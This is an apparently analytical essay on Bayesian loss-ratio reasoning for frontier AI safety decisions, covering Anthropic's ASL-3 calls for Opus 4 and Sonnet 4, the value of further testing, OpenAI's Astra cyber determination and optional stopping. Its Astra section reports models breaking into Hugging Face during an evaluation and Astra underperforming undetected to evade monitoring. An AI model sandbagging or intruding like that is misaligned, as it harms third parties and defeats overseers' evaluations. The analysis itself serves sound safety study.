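The exam does little to distinguish the models, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts. Results on the knowledge questions suggest that neither model was dangerous, although Anthropic considers the human grading unreliable. The long tasks and the expert conversations support treating Opus 4 more cautiously. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

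None of these tests has a published likelihood ratio, but we can work out how strong the evidence would need to be. At a loss ratio of 36, and starting from the trial's 29%, leaving Opus 4 unprotected would be justified only if the other evidence were 15 times as probable from a model below the capability threshold as from one above it. Nothing in the table looks that reassuring. For Sonnet 4, starting from 0.5%, the evidence would have to be more than five times as probable from a model above the threshold to justify adding the safeguards. If we start from the simulation's 2.9% instead, Sonnet 4 should already have them, and removing them would require mildly reassuring evidence.

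The virology tasks don't provide that reassurance. Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both, so Anthropic's own rule called for further evaluation. Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in line of 80%, but a score below 80% shows only that the test hasn't proved the model dangerous. The company's policy at the time required stronger safeguards for any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) goes further and says that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". That fairly describes an uplift of 1.70, but not obviously a score of 64% on a test where 50% is the limit for ruling a model out.

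The evidence from physical laboratories was very weak. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, an Anthropic post from September 2025, describes a pilot from the previous year in which eight people attempted basic laboratory work. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. With so few people and such easy tasks, finding no difference hardly changes the probability that a model helps. The good results matter more for the size of the loss, since they suggest that inexperience in the lab may protect the public less than many experts think.

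Ho and Berg considered sceptics' main objections. Some argue that making a biological weapon requires physical skills that people learn only by practice, and others that it requires a well-equipped laboratory. Existing tests did not properly cover either obstacle. Ho and Berg accepted that both matter but thought sceptics might overstate them, since virologists don't single out physical skill as the main difficulty and many people already have access to laboratories.

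Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4, because the danger was plausible and nobody could rule it out. The two conclusions are compatible because even a fairly small probability justifies safeguards when missing a crossing is much worse than a false alarm.

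But Ho and Berg's argument doesn't identify where precaution should stop. They describe OpenAI's o4-mini as broadly as capable as Opus 4, and nobody knew how it would do in Anthropic's trial. If weak evidence and a plausible danger justify extra safeguards for Opus 4, they seem to justify them for o4-mini too. The same argument could cover Sonnet 4. Separating the cases requires a probability for each, and Ho and Berg don't offer any. In fairness to Anthropic, Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published clear risk thresholds for their individual evaluations, so nobody could attempt even this rough reconstruction for those companies' models.

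### Why the implied ratio isn't a belief

Anthropic says that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to begin improving them through use. The range from 2.4 to 200 therefore cannot be read as Anthropic's opinion of how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm.

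So Opus 4 would have received the safeguards even with an uplift of 1.5. If the trial could not have changed that decision, the lower limit of 2.4 does not show how the company weighs the two mistakes. Only the Sonnet 4 decision still depended on evidence, and it gives just the upper limit.

The value of practice also lowers the cutoff probability for using the safeguards. If $S$ is their cost, $H$ is the harm they prevent, and $B$ is the value of what the developer learns by using them, the cutoff falls from $S/H$ to $(S-B)/H$. With the probability of a crossing at 29% and $B$ at zero, $H$ has to be at least 3.4 times $S$. If $B$ is half of $S$, $H$ has to be only 1.7 times $S$. If $B$ equals $S$, the developer should add the safeguards even to a model that has almost certainly not crossed the threshold. If a developer added safeguards partly for practice, an outsider who assumed that $B$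 was zero would overestimate how much it feared biological attacks.

Anthropic also expected the protections to be only a modest burden. Its classifiers targeted a narrow class of harmful information, and it predicted moderate extra computing costs and mistaken refusals in a small part of its traffic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) later described the burden on the company's operations as reasonable. The decision was also partly reversible, since Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. A low $S$ raises the loss ratio even if the company's view of the harm stays the same.

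The cost of safeguards and the harm they prevent can differ between models, so the two models may not share a ratio. If they don't, we can't combine a lower limit from Opus 4 with an upper limit from Sonnet 4.

Outsiders don't know Anthropic's probabilities either. The company withheld some of its thresholds and results as sensitive. It gave decision-makers the scores achieved by any version of each model during training, a cautious choice that would tend to raise their estimates. If the decision-makers privately gave Opus 4 only a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold, protecting it would imply a ratio above 19 instead of 2.4.

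It is also unclear whose belief the ratio would represent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the determinations after receiving a report from the testing team and a critique from a separate team. In its post that September, Anthropic wrote that its staff were still debating how large the biological risk was and whether anyone could meaningfully estimate it. Two people in that debate could have supported the same safeguards for Opus 4, one because a crossing seemed likely and the other because the safeguards imposed little burden.

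## Deciding now or testing further

In May 2025, Anthropic could have kept testing Claude Opus 4 instead of releasing it with stricter safeguards. A free and instant test never makes the best decision worse on average. But real tests cost money and time, and a test is worth nothing if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. The net value of a further test is

$$V = \min_a E[\ell(a)] \;-\; E_x\big[\min_a E[\ell(a)\mid x]\big] \;-\; C$$

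where $\ell(a)$ is the loss from action $a$, $x$ is the test result, and $C$ is the cost of testing and delay. The first term is the expected loss of the best decision now. The second is the average loss if the developer sees the result first and then makes the best decision.

The invented test from the first section flags 90% of models that have crossed the threshold and 20% of those that haven't. The prior probability of a crossing is 20%, the loss ratio is 10, and one false alarm counts as a loss of 1. Without the test, declaring has an expected loss of 0.80, compared with 2 for not declaring, so the developer should declare. With the test, it would declare only after a flag. False alarms then add 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and missed crossings add 0.2 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.20. The total is 0.36, so the test is worth up to 0.44. If a false alarm costs $500 million, as in the biological estimate, the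 developer should pay up to $220 million for the test, including the cost of delay.

At a loss ratio of 100, the same test has no value, because even a clear result leaves a 3% probability, which is above the 1% cutoff. The test has value only when $L$ is between about 0.9 and 32. Its value peaks at 0.56 when $L$ is 4, the ratio at which a developer without the test would be indifferent between declaring and not declaring.

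High stakes therefore don't automatically justify more testing, though they can justify a better test. A test that detected 99% of dangerous models, with the same false-alarm rate, would be worth 0.44 at $L = 100$.

Running the original test twice would also help. If the runs are independent, two clear results lower the probability to 0.4%. The pair is worth 0.31 although a single run is worth nothing, so a developer that considers only the next test can stop testing too early. At $L = 10$, the first run provides most of the value, and a second run after a clear result is worth only 0.08. At $L = 100$, no number of clear results would be enough unless the chance of concealment was below 4%.

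### What to do while waiting

The harm from delay depends on the protections in place during the test. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit to build, and a released model that has crossed the threshold does 11 units of harm without them, spread evenly over six months. The loss ratio is still 10. If the test takes a month and the developer releases the model with ordinary protections in the meantime, the value of testing falls from 0.44 to 0.11. If the test takes more than about 40 days, the developer would do better to declare the threshold crossed at once.

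Now suppose interim safeguards stop 80% of the harm and cost 0.1 a month. A one-month test is then worth 0.30, and testing is worthwhile for up to about three months. Keeping the interim safeguards for all six months would have an expected loss of 1.04, slightly more than the cost of building the full safeguards, so they make sense only as a temporary measure.

A developer could also withhold the model, which protects the public from misuse but delays every benefit. It loses this option once it publishes the weights.

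Waiting for more test results is less risky when testing starts well before a model reaches the threshold. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025), developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they set safety buffers below their thresholds. They may measure a buffer in months or in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The buffer should be at least as long as the safeguards take to build. If building them takes three months and the buffer is one month, the developer could have a dangerous model for two months with only interim protection.

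### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. This was a preliminary assessment, not a determination, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

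Although OpenAI had not released Astra, thieves could still steal its weights, or the model could attack other systems during training or testing. Other OpenAI models had broken into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. OpenAI therefore restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused any internal activity that did not meet the new rules.

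These interim safeguards raised computing costs and delayed work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run, but these steps were partly a response to the Hugging Face attack, so we can't attribute all of that delay to waiting for a determination on Astra.

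Meanwhile, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the company worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test. This version used 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the previous model and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold.

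The expert assessments are the most persuasive evidence, because a model below the threshold would be unlikely to achieve those results. The perfect score is weaker evidence, since a less capable model might have memorized the answers. OpenAI doesn't explain how success against one browser and one operating system shows that Astra could attack "many" critical systems, though it may have had unpublished evidence.

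It is harder to tell whether the extra tests were worth running for guiding action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had started with a 30% probability that its model had crossed the threshold, and that an expert assessment succeeds with 60% of models that have crossed it and 1% of those that haven't. Success would raise the probability to 96%, and failure would lower it to 15%. At a loss ratio of 10, the developer should declare in both cases, so the test would have no value for the decision even though a success is nearly conclusive. At a loss ratio of 3, the test would reduce the expected loss by a third of the loss from a false alarm.

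OpenAI's August posts don't describe any result that would have cleared Astra. Such a result would have been hard to trust anyway, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring.

However, the tests probably caused little extra delay, since OpenAI was building safeguards at the same time. A firm determination may also have helped the company justify restrictions that legitimate users would dislike. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said he didn't want to keep powerful models "to a chosen few", according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026).

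OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it moves from internal use to release. Each review should have its own loss ratio, because a mistake is easier to correct in a sealed research environment than after a public release.

### When to stop testing

A developer that tests a model repeatedly may be tempted to stop when it likes the result. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) calls this cheating in conventional significance testing, because the stated error rate depends on the researcher having accounted for the stopping rule.

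A posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule if the developer counts every result. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts at a dangerous task, with the second success on the last attempt. If its chance of success is $q$, the probability of that exact sequence is

$$q^2(1-q)^8$$

whether the testers had planned ten attempts or had planned to stop after two successes. If $q$ is 30% for models that have crossed the threshold and 10% for the rest, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 under either plan.

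According to *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018), the statistician George Barnard was probably the first to state this principle, in the late 1940s. Leonard Savage heard it from him in 1952 and thought it scandalously wrong. Savage later changed his mind, and *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes him as saying he could scarcely believe anyone still resisted it.

The principle applies only if the decision to stop depends solely on results that the developer includes in the analysis. If testers stop because an informal session alarmed them, their decision is itself evidence about the model, and leaving out the session gives the wrong posterior.

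**Repeated testing changes the error rates.** Suppose a developer with a 20% prior and a loss ratio of 10 runs the invented test up to five times, and the runs are independent. It clears the model as soon as the probability of a crossing falls below 9.1%, and declares the threshold crossed if it hasn't cleared the model after five runs. Compared with running the test once, the developer misses more of the models that have crossed (12.5% instead of 10%) but raises false alarms for fewer of those that haven't (2% instead of 20%). The posteriors are still correct, and about 3% of the models it clears have crossed the threshold.

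Discarding results is much worse than stopping early. Suppose the developer runs the test up to five times, stops at the first clear result and reports only that result. A reader who thinks the developer ran the test once would put the probability of a crossing at 3%. But a dangerous model has a 41% chance of producing at least one clear result in five runs, and a harmless model almost always produces one. A reader who knows about this practice but not the number of runs should put the probability at 9.3%, just above the cutoff. If the developer got four flags before the clear result, a reader who saw all five results would put it at 93%.

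Developers can hide results without meaning to deceive anyone. Testers may call an early run a pilot, or look for bugs only after a result they didn't expect. They can reduce this problem by logging each run before it starts, along with what would make it invalid. An auditor should ask for that log as well as the final results.

People who distrust the developer's prior can still put an upper limit on the chance that repeated testing wrongly clears a model. If the detection rates are right, a model that has crossed the threshold has at most a one in nine chance of ever producing nine-to-one evidence that it hasn't, however long testing continues. With a 20% prior and a loss ratio of 36, the developer needs evidence that strong to clear a model, so it would clear at most 11% of models that have crossed the threshold.

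But *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) shows that only some Bayesian tests have such a guarantee. The guarantee holds when each hypothesis has one fixed detection rate, and can fail when a hypothesis covers a range of rates. *Safe Testing* (2019) develops tests that keep their error guarantees no matter when the researcher stops testing.

Gandenberger (2017), in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*, argues that stopping rules can matter to a Bayesian's decision even when they don't affect the posterior. If a regulator lets developers choose when to stop testing, they can choose rules that suit their own loss ratios. The regulator might therefore require a fixed number of runs, even though the stopping rule wouldn't change what it concluded from a complete set of results.

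### Choosing the next task

A developer can also save money by choosing which task to repeat. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each prompt in a benchmark its own success rate, with a Beta prior that they update after each run. They want to estimate how many prompts have a success rate above some level, such as 90%, so they next run the prompt that they expect to reduce the variance of that count the most. Choosing prompts this way doesn't bias the posterior, because the updates include every run.

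On two benchmarks for AI agents, one with simulated household tasks and one with web research, the method needed 43–44% fewer runs on average than cycling through the prompts. On MT-Bench, which compares two models' answers, it needed less than half as many. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it did not clearly reduce the number of runs when the researchers counted prompts that the model refused more than 95% of the time. Almost every prompt was near or above that cutoff, so all of them needed many runs. With a cutoff of 80% or lower, the method needed 54–84% fewer runs.

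Repeated runs also showed that a single run can overstate a model's reliability and understate what a determined user could do with it. In one run, an agent answered 17 of 27 web-research questions correctly, but the most likely number of questions on which its success rate exceeded 90% was 6. An agent in the household simulation failed 4 of 15 tasks in a single run, yet there was a 90% probability that it could complete even the hardest task on at least 3% of attempts. At 3%, a user who could recognise success would have an even chance of seeing it within 23 attempts.

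The method has the wrong target for a capability threshold because it reduces uncertainty about a benchmark, while the developer wants to reduce the expected loss from its decision. If the probability of a crossing is 0.1% and the cutoff is 2.7%, a more precise estimate helps only if it could plausibly move the probability past the cutoff. The developer could keep the procedure but pick the task whose result would lower the expected loss most per dollar. Kher and colleagues also treat the prompts as independent, which is doubtful when several tasks depend on the same skill.

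### Trying the rule on simulated models

A developer can simulate its decision rule before using it on a real model. The developer draws a true capability for each of, say, 10,000 imaginary models, generates test results for them, applies the rule and counts the mistakes. If 2,000 of the models have crossed the threshold, the simulation can estimate a miss rate of 12.5% to within about 1.5 percentage points.

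The US Food and Drug Administration recommends similar work in its nonbinding draft guidance of January 2026, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The guidance distinguishes the analysis prior, which a company uses to interpret its results, from the design priors, which it uses to generate simulated trials. It says the company should try several design priors, including pessimistic ones, to see how the trial would perform if the company's own assumptions were wrong.

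The five-run rule shows why this is useful. The table gives its expected losses at a loss ratio of 10, excluding the cost of testing. The rule is simple enough to calculate these exactly, without simulation. In every row, the developer still assumes a 20% prior and the invented test's original detection rates.

| What is actually true | Declare without testing | One run | Up to five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
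| The developer's assumptions | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 40% of models have crossed | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| The test flags only 70% of dangerous models | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 30% of dangerous models imitate harmless ones | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

If the test is as accurate as the developer believes, running it up to five times is the best policy. But if it flags only 70% of dangerous models, this policy is worse than declaring the threshold crossed without testing, because each extra run gives a dangerous model another chance to be cleared. An error in the prior matters much less here than an error in the detection rate.

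The FDA describes three ways to set the probability that a trial must reach to count as a success. A company can choose a probability that limits the false positive rate, usually to 2.5%. It can rely on the posterior directly if the prior accurately summarises existing knowledge, or it can minimise expected loss, as the loss-ratio rule does. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the first approach would be to cap the rate of missed crossings. With the rule above, a 10% cap would rule out the five-run policy, even though that policy has the lowest expected loss when the assumptions hold.

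The FDA also asks companies to specify a criterion for every point at which a trial could stop early, document which outside data they used or excluded, and explain how they avoided selecting only favourable information. Companies that rely on simulations should provide a full report with the code, and those using complex designs should compare them with simpler ones. An AI developer could follow nearly all of this without revealing any dangerous test questions.

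Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician, worries that the FDA's approach will help researchers manipulate data to get the result they want. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) quotes one of his slides: "Bayesian statistics is wonderful, until other people start doing it." Simulations don't remove this danger, since a developer could simulate only the conditions that favour its rule. But if it published the code, critics could rerun the simulations with their own detection rates. In this example, anyone who thought the test flagged fewer than about 74% of dangerous models would want the developer to declare the threshold crossed immediately instead of running the test up to five times.
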